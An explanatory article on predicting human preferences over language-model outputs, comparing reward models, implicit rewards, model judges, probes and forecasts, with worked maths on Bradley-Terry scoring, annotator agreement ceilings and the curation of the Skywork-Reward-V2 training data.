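# Predicting which AI outputs people prefer: reward models, language-model judges, probes and forecasts compared

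## What a preference predictor does and which kinds there are

A preference predictor is a program that estimates which of several outputs of a language model people would prefer. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer requests. That training, and much of the testing that goes with it, depends on people's opinions of the answers, which are slow and expensive to collect. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the cost of collecting them well at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. A predictor learns from a limited number of human choices, or uses the judgement of an existing model, and then scores new outputs without asking anyone.

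*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes guidelines for its annotators, the people who compare responses for the dataset. One example in the guidelines is the question "Who won the Euro 2024?", about the European football championship. The first response names Spain as the winner, on 13 July 2024 in Munich, and the second names England, on 14 July 2024 in Berlin. Spain won on 14 July in Berlin, so the first response has two facts wrong and the second has one. An annotator who follows the guidelines picks the first response because it correctly names the winner, which is what the user asked about, whereas a program that only counted mistakes would pick the second.

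The basic unit of data in this field is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label for the preferred one. The label usually comes from a person, but in some datasets it comes from a language model. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in UltraFeedback and Nectar.

The guidelines can't settle every choice between two responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one about healing taking time. For their own dataset, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to go by personal opinion alone and to ignore what the company might value. The HelpSteer3 annotators had nearly opposite instructions, with a ranked list of criteria that put overall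 helpfulness first and correctness second. Both teams call the result a preference, but a predictor trained on one dataset learns something a little different from one trained on the other. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whose choices were predicted and what instructions those people had.

### What the predictions are for

The most direct use of a preference predictor is to rank candidate responses. A developer draws N responses to one prompt from the generator, the model that writes the responses, and keeps the one with the highest predicted preference. This is called best-of-N sampling, and it leaves the generator unchanged.

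Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights. The generator writes a response, the predictor's score serves as the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. In a game or a control problem, the environment supplies the reward. Here, as Lambert explains, developers first have to learn the reward from people, and any mistakes in the learned reward become part of the generator's training target.

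The same judgements can also be used for evaluation. A developer can compare a new model with an old one by running both on the same prompts and counting how often a predictor ranks the new model's response higher. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge.

A company that runs models of different sizes also has to decide which one should handle each prompt, preferably before any of them starts responding. This decision is called routing. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) fitted a small predictor for each of five models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score after a penalty for its size. Their router did better than a rule that picks the model with the best average in the prompt's category, such as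 coding or mathematics.

### How a language model turns text into probabilities

Predictors differ mainly in what they take as input, so it helps to know roughly how a language model works. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A stack of layers then computes a vector of numbers for each token, and each layer revises each token's vector using the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) studies Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model whose hidden states each have 2,048 numbers.

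To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix, which gives one number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts those numbers into probabilities. The generator draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again. It follows that a model assigns a probability to any complete response, including one that it did not write. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the probability of response *y* to prompt *x* is the product over its tokens:

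$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

where $y_k$ is the *k*th token and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it.

A predictor can work from the text itself, from hidden states or from these probabilities. Anyone who can use a model can see the text it produces. Getting its hidden states requires the model's weights, which a company generally doesn't share if it offers the model only through a commercial interface.

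### Scores and pairwise accuracy

Most predictors give each response a number, its score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Chess ratings rest on the same idea. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt *x*, with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ is

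$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The model also rules out cycles, so if it predicts that people on balance prefer A to B and B to C, it also predicts that they prefer A to C.

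The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every response's score changes no prediction, so the formula doesn't set a common scale across prompts. If an answer about football scores 4 and a poem scores 2, the football answer isn't necessarily better. This doesn't affect the ranking of candidates, which all answer the same prompt. But routing relies on forecasting scores from the prompt, and Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that scores might not be predictable this way if their level is arbitrary from prompt to prompt. In their experiments, the scores were predictable. They speculate that reward models learn a single scale because the training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each.

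The standard measure of a preference predictor is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs held out from training in which it scores the preferred response higher. A tie counts as half. A predictor that gets 68 pairs out of 100 right, ties on 4 and misses 28 has an accuracy of 70%. Random guessing would get 50% on average, and so would a predictor that gave every response the same score.

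Chance is easy to beat, so a simple rule is a useful second baseline. On HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose between two replies, Kirin found that always picking the longer reply predicts the choice correctly 51.8% of the time, while a linear classifier on Ouro's hidden states is correct 61.5% of the time. The classifier uses information besides length, but it doesn't capture much of what influenced the annotators' choices.

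Pairwise accuracy also ignores the strength of a preference. Wang and colleagues let annotators choose among three strengths in each direction, from slightly better to much better, or declare neither response valid. A wrong prediction lowers accuracy by the same amount whether the preferred response was slightly better or much better.

### Five kinds of predictor

| Predictor | What it reads | What it learns from | Access to a model's internals |
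|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and finished response | Preference pairs | Weights of the model that developers fine-tune; nothing from the generator |
| Implicit reward | Probabilities of the response under a tuned model and a reference model | Preference pairs | Token probabilities from both models; weights for the tuning |
| Language-model judge | Instructions, prompt and one or more finished responses | Nothing beyond ordinary training, or examples of judging | None in use; weights or a tuning service for special training |
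| Probe on hidden states | Hidden states of a fixed model as it processes prompt and response | Preference pairs | Hidden states of that model, which need not be the generator |
| Forecast before or during writing | Prompt alone, or the generator's hidden states | Usually scores of responses the generator wrote earlier | None for the prompt alone; otherwise the generator's hidden states |

Developers build a reward model by fine-tuning a language model (training its weights further) on preference pairs. A linear layer computes a single score from the model's final hidden state. Reward models are the usual preference predictors for reinforcement learning.

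An implicit reward doesn't use the extra layer. It measures how much more probable a tuned language model makes a response than a reference model does. The reference is usually the same model before tuning. The comparison is needed because raw probability is a poor score. Each additional token multiplies it by a number no greater than one, so long responses tend to be improbable whatever their quality. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model and an implicit reward generalise differently even when they start from the same language model and use the same data and training objective. They also found that the implicit reward depends more on the particular words of a response.

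A language-model judge gives its verdict in text. A developer gives the model instructions, the prompt and the responses, and asks for a choice or a rating. An influential early judging prompt, which Lambert reprints, calls for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie, and includes an instruction not to favour a response for its position or length. A judge is the only kind of predictor that needs neither extra training nor access to a model's internals. The kinds overlap somewhat. In one variant, the developer asks a model whether a response is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score.

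A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, trained on the hidden states of a model whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe is similar to a reward model, since both can compute their output as a linear function of a hidden state. But training a reward model also changes the hidden states to suit the task. The benchmark *JudgeBreak* compares probes with reward models and prompted judges by pairwise accuracy in 95 settings, from summaries to creative writing.

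A forecast predicts preference before the response is complete. Hasanaliyev and colleagues drew 32 responses from each generator for every training prompt, averaged a reward model's scores for them, and fitted a linear function to predict that average from a numerical summary of the prompt. They used no human labels at this stage, so the forecast reproduces the reward model's judgments, including its errors about what people prefer.

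### Preference, correctness and behaviour

Preference and correctness overlap, but they are not the same. Both responses about Euro 2024 contain errors, and one is still preferred. Lambert's example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from ChatGPT and one from Claude, has no correct answer. He also notes that the chosen response in a preference pair is often only better than the alternative. Wang and colleagues searched their annotators' written reasons for keywords and found that 49.4% mentioned correctness (62.4% for STEM questions), 49.5% mentioned coherence and 31.2% mentioned length. The true shares are probably higher, because the search recognised only a fixed list of common words.

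People confuse predicting preference with predicting correctness partly because the same tools can do both. An outcome reward model estimates whether an answer is right, and learns from answers that a person or program has checked. A developer can also train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and its design will be the same as that of a model trained on human preferences.

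Some benchmarks separate human preference from correctness. Preference Proxy Evaluations, which *J1* (2025) uses to test trained judges, has one part with 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, and another with 12,700 pairs of answers to questions that a program can check. JudgeBench tests only correctness. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* entry, a judge has to pick the correct response from a pair on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. Wang and colleagues report 73.7% on JudgeBench for a reward model that learned from human preferences. That score measures how well the model finds correct answers, not how often it would agree with a new annotator.

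Predicting what a model will write is a separate task, because it concerns the generator and not its readers. An assistant whose training data end in May 2023 will probably reply to the football question that the tournament has not yet taken place. Someone who knows the cut-off date can predict that reply without predicting whether users will like it. Forecasting preference requires predicting both what the generator will write and how the result will score. The forecast can fail because the generator is erratic, even if the reward model scores every finished response accurately.

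Researchers also study which tasks language models themselves favour. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses probes to predict how highly Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B value different tasks. The technique resembles probing for human preference, and the vocabulary is almost identical, but these probes predict the model's own valuation rather than which response a person would choose.

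## Collecting comparisons and finding the highest accuracy they allow

Developers get preference labels from paid annotators, experts, users of a public site or another AI model. The source affects what a label means, and people from the same source often disagree about the same pair of outputs. Their disagreement limits how accurate any predictor can be.

### Who makes the comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, but pairs from the same ranking aren't independent opinions. When the team shuffled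 all the pairs together as separate training examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

These contractors were judging answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what the user wanted. They were also told to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so a predictor that matched every training label would still get some of the evaluation labels wrong.

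Experts cost more than crowd workers and often choose differently. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These pairs are easier than average, so the gap is probably larger in the rest of the data. Both groups' labels ranked six models in the same order. Jha attributes this largely to the wide gaps between those models, and estimates that a ranking of ten would have an 86% chance of changing. A reward model trains on individual labels, so the choice of group probably affects it more directly than it affects a ranking.

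Users who judge answers to their own prompts don't have to guess what the prompt meant. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions to the model, they preferred the answer without memories 41.9% of the time and the one with memories 38.7% of the time. Language-model judges and reward models favoured the answers with memories much more often than the users did, even with access to the same memories. However, usually only one user judges each conversation, so disagreement between raters can't be measured. Jha had to leave out PRISM, another preference dataset, for this reason.

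AI labels are the cheapest, and on some tasks they are better than crowd labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers text-annotation tasks from 14 papers and measures agreement with human coders by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Language models averaged 0.329 and crowd workers 0.199, but those tasks were not preference comparisons. On MultiPref, Jha found that three language-model judges agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. A model trained on AI labels learns to predict that AI's choices, so its developer has to check separately how well those choices match the choices of the people whose preferences it is meant to predict.

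### Ties and the number of raters

Some datasets let people declare a tie and others force a choice. A forced choice between two equally good responses is nearly random, so no predictor can learn it. Allowing ties creates a different problem, because people differ in how readily they declare them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a choice of one response. When two of them both chose a response, they usually chose the same one.

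The rule for combining votes also affects how often experts and crowd workers disagree. Each MultiPref pair was judged by two experts and two crowd workers, so many votes were split, and Jha tried several ways of breaking the ties. Depending on the rule, the two groups chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all pairs.

Asking several people about each pair shows which pairs are contested, but most teams keep only the majority label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed on which response was better, excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, were diverging. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators had disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref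 cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt was a factor in about a fifth of each. Errors in a response, which one annotator might notice and another miss, were a factor in 14% and 24%. So most of the disagreement comes from differences in taste or interpretation, which more careful annotators would not remove.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose that 90% of people prefer the same response in half of a test set's pairs, and 60% do in the other half. The label for each pair comes from one randomly chosen person. The best possible predictor always picks the response that the majority prefers, so it matches the label 90% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, for an overall accuracy of 75%. More data or computing power would not raise that figure unless the predictor knew something about the individual rater.

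A more realistic predictor picks the majority's response in 80% of each kind of pair. On the clear pairs it matches the label with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, where the second term counts mistakes that match a dissenting rater's label. On the contested pairs the probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Its measured accuracy is therefore 65%, only ten points below the 75% ceiling.

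| What is compared | Clear pairs (90% agree) | Contested pairs (60% agree) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of the majority, with one rater | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Predictor that finds the majority 80% of the time, with one rater | 74% | 56% | 65% |
| One rater, with another rater | 82% | 52% | 67% |
| Perfect predictor of the majority, with the majority vote of three raters | 97% | 65% | 81% |

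Two raters agree with each other only 67% of the time, which is less than the 75% ceiling. This is because either rater may hold the minority view, whereas the perfect predictor never does. People often treat agreement between raters as the ceiling, but it is a lower bound. If *A* is the average agreement between two people who each have to pick a side, and the raters are random draws from one pool, the highest possible accuracy *C* against a single rater satisfies

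$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling equals *A* if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and it reaches the upper limit if people split in the same proportion on every pair. With 67% agreement, the ceiling is between 67% and 79%. Majority labels raise it further, as the last row of the table shows, because a majority of three people is less likely than a single person to disagree with the wider population.

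### How often people agree

| Study | Who judged | What is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | About 40 screened contractors | Two contractors | 72.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues (2023) | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Two people | 63% with ties, 81% without |
| *HREF* (2024) | 16 screened crowd workers, four per pair | One person with the others | 67.0% |
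| Lv and colleagues (2026) | 16 people with at least a master's degree, three per pair | Two people | 71.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | Professional designers, five per pair | One designer with the others | 74.1% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) | Ten users | The same person three days later | 68.0% |

High agreement doesn't prove that raters are good. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired a separate group of contractors without screening them, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. A reward model predicted the choices of the contractors it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. The 72.4% is almost the same as the screened contractors' agreement with each other, but the formula puts the ceiling anywhere from 73% to 84%, so the model may have been well below it.

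Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes on answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They report agreement with and without ties, and the two figures differ mainly because random guessing gets 33% when a tie is an option and 50% when it isn't. On votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, more often than people agreed with each other. GPT-4 could achieve this without being a better judge than the people, because a predictor that usually sides with the majority will agree with individuals more often than they agree among themselves.

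Agreement also depends on the kind of task. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven categories, even though every annotator had passed a qualification test. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.503 for law and 0.348 for the arts. All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs.

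Lv and colleagues are too favourable in concluding that their predictor, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap to 71.4%, the agreement figure they call a practical upper bound. Their test labels are majority votes of at least three experts, and for votes of three the same reasoning gives a ceiling between 71% and 92%. We can't tell from the agreement figure alone how much of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

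It is better to estimate the ceiling directly, as Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did in *TASTE*, a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs. Five designers compared every pair, and a single designer agreed with the others 74.1% of the time. A small network trained on the data reached 61.1%. Its improvement over chance (50%) was a little under half that of a single designer.

Even a predictor fitted to one person would have limited accuracy, because people don't always repeat their own choices. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had only 75 comparisons, so its figures are rough. Users chose the same response again in 34 of 46 cases where they had found it much better, and in 17 of 29 where they had found it slightly better. The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. Its reported accuracy on these was 72.8%, and would probably be lower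 on everything users see.

### Why people score above 90% on filtered pairs

Some benchmarks report much higher human agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), which tests predictors on text and images, reports 95.6% agreement across three tasks: making images, editing them, and writing text with images in it. Three paid annotators had judged each pair on a seven-point scale. The team removed pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, pairs whose average rating was close to the middle of the scale, and pairs that the majority called a tie, which left about half the pairs. For a fourth task, visual reasoning, every preferred response had a correct answer and reasoning in which none of the three annotators found a major error. The rejected response had either a wrong answer or reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

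Filtering has a similar effect. If a benchmark kept only the clear pairs in the worked example, the ceiling would rise from 75% to 90% with the same raters and predictor. Teams also usually measure agreement with the same votes they used for filtering, which inflates the result. Suppose three people judge every pair in the example and the team keeps only the unanimous ones. Agreement among those three is now 100%, but they agreed on some contested pairs by chance, and a fourth person would agree with the label only 80% of the time.

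Hu and colleagues also had nine AI models judge each pair in both orders before any person saw it, and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. The two filters left few pairs that are easy for models or hard for people. The benchmark is therefore good at separating strong predictors from weak ones, but the gap between people (over 90%) and Gemini 3 Pro (74% to 80%) overstates the difference on ordinary pairs.

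### What a single score recovers when people differ

The Bradley-Terry model requires the odds for different pairs to fit together. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they have to prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Real choices often don't follow this pattern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what training produces in either case. They start from the data. For a prompt *x*, let $p(y_1,y_2\mid x)$ be the probability that a pair in the dataset has $y_1$ as the preferred response and $y_2$ as the rejected one. A score *r* reproduces the preferences exactly if and only if

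$$\log\frac{p(y_1,y_2\mid x)}{p(y_2,y_1\mid x)}=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

for every pair in the data. One way to guarantee that such a score exists is to draw the preferred responses from one source and the rejected ones independently from another, as developers do when they pair a good generator with a bad one. Human choices come with no such guarantee.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, training still converges to the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the learned ranking depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives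 every response the same score and predicts 50% throughout. If the data never compare C with A, the fit ranks A above B and B above C, and predicts that 69% prefer A to C, when only 40% do.

Differences between raters can distort the scores even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on pooled raters ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The trained model therefore scores B above A, although most people prefer A to B. Its accuracy over the three pairs is 67%, while a predictor that followed the majority on each pair would reach 73%.

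More labels of the same type wouldn't solve this. A 60–40 split might come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes, or from a single group in which everyone is unsure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices alone can't identify the types of rater behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Trained reward models' predictions also do little to show that a pair is contested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a widely used reward model, on MultiPref. The model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning on pairs with a clear agreed preference, and still 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

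Cycles seem to be a smaller problem than disagreement, at least in votes on whole models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examined 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds between models, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it could come from pooling different prompts and voters.

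Xing's main concern is raters' limited attention. An even split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few raters noticed, and a Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. In Xing's mathematical model, the strength of a preference is the real difference in quality multiplied by the attention raters give it. When the signal is weak, halving the attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to tell which response is better. Fewer, more careful comparisons can then be more useful than many quick ones.

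## Training a reward model on comparisons

Once developers have a set of preference pairs, they usually train a reward model on them. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), reward models most often output a single number per response, because it is simple and reinforcement learning can use it directly. The training is fairly standard, so the developer's main decisions are which pairs to train on and where in the model to read the score.

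### From a base model to a score

The developer first picks a base model, usually one that already follows instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The choice matters even at equal size. With the same training pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, and the Qwen3 model of that size averaged 79.3.

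The pairs then need cleaning. Liu and colleagues removed pairs with an empty response, then exact duplicates, then anything that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, since training on test questions inflates a model's benchmark score. Their duplicate check compared the conversation, the preferred response and the rejected response, in that order, so it misses two copies of a pair with opposite labels. Such conflicts did harm in the team's early experiments, where reward models trained on mixtures of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant features such as text formatting.

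The developer then replaces the layer that computes token probabilities with one that computes a single number. Its input is the last layer's hidden state for the final token, because only the final token comes after the whole response. If $h_{x,y}$ is that hidden state and $u$ is a list of weights of the same length, the score is

$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model each list has 4,096 numbers, so the new layer is tiny compared with the model below it.

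Training adjusts $u$, and usually all the base model's weights too, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. With $y_i^+$ for the preferred response in pair $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the rejected one, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives the preferred response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.69 = 0.37. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 as the difference grows, so training on this pair raises the first score and lowers the second, each with weight 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the loss would be 1.17, and training would move the scores in the opposite directions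 with weight 0.69.

Wrong labels do the most damage when the model is confident in the correct answer. If it scores the better output five points higher, the gradient on the score gap has a size of only 0.007 for a correct label but 0.993 for an incorrect one. A few mislabelled pairs can therefore outweigh many correct ones late in training, which is one reason to spend money on checking labels.

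Liu and colleagues trained on each pair once. In the final runs they computed each update from 10,240 pairs instead of 256, which reduced computing by about 35% and left accuracy unchanged. During training a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keeps the best one. While they were building their dataset, Liu and colleagues trained on pairs that language models had labelled but chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on pairs that people had verified. A checkpoint that had only learned to reproduce the language models' mistakes would score badly on the verified pairs.

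### Why scores for different prompts don't share a scale

Training doesn't fix the overall level of Bradley-Terry scores. Raising both scores in the worked example by the same amount, to 101.2 and 100.4, would leave the loss and gradient unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. Comparisons can therefore identify the correct group of equivalent functions, but can't distinguish between the functions in it.

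Some developers shift the scores so that their average is zero for every prompt, which makes reinforcement learning less noisy. The shift also removes any real information about which prompts the generator handles well.

The size of a point also varies between models. *reward-lens* (2026) measured the average score gap between the two responses in a pair for two reward models. The gaps were 4 to 10 points for an older Skywork model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and 0.02 to 0.10 points for ArmoRM, which predicts separate attributes. A rule that rejects any response less than one point better than the alternative would make sense for the Skywork model but would reject everything scored by ArmoRM.

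### Data matters more than the form of the loss

Researchers have proposed many changes to the loss and to the score layer. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and none of the variants with a modified loss had a better average score than the original. They caution that this result covers only one family of models. They also found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench, the oldest benchmark for reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data.

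To see how much the data matter, researchers trained a reward model in the same way on each of 39 public preference datasets. Average scores over seven benchmarks ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. Training on all the datasets merged gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset. A dataset of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged 61.7, near the bottom, but had the highest score of all, 69.4, on the benchmark made up of Chatbot Arena votes. So the best training data for predicting a particular group's choices may rank low when scores are averaged over many benchmarks.

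### How Skywork-Reward-V2's developers curated their pairs

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of them, and many labels were unreliable. The researchers then sorted the collection in two stages, using human annotators only in the first.

In the first stage, language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and how to judge that pair. Annotators used these notes to check the label. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, did this for about nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, or roughly 100,000 in total.

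The team then repeated a cycle eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones.
2. For each verified pair, they looked up similar pairs in the unchecked pool. They took eight if the model had ranked the verified pair wrongly, and fewer the more confidently it had been right. A correct prediction with probability 0.69 called for three.
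3. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt.

This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, the team sorted the rest using two reward models, the best one from the first stage and one trained only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the second model and with either the first model or the language-model judges. That left 26 million pairs. People who checked a sample agreed with the label on 86% of the pairs the filter had kept, and with the reversed label on 92% of the pairs it had marked for reversal.

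The team tested how much each ingredient helped, using an early version with 16 million pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores for models trained on the pairs collected up to each point in the first stage.

| Training pairs | At the start | After one cycle | After eight cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human labels | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
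| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the team's starting model. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture, 1.8% of the total, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

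Human labelling helped much more when annotators had good tools. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the descriptive notes and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search and language models. Each version used a different subset of pairs, and the subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance.

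These results partly reflect what the team counted as a good label. Annotators worked first on objective, uncontroversial pairs and threw out those they couldn't decide. About three-quarters of the collection is in the objective group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed guideline for each pair may miss minority preferences. Their method is well suited to pairs where most people would agree on the better response, but less useful for pairs that divide people.

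### Results on seven benchmarks

Seven of the eight models in the released series trained on the 26 million curated pairs. The eighth, marked 40M, also trained on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Model | Average | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RMB | RewardBench | RewardBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 85.2 | 61.3 |
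| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 93.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 93.7 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.3 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 89.9 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 93.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 96.4 | 84.1 |
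| Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 88.6 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 86.5 |
| *Earlier Skywork model, 8B* | 69.1 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 93.1 | 71.8 |
| *Best earlier open model, 70B* | 73.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 95.1 | 76.5 |

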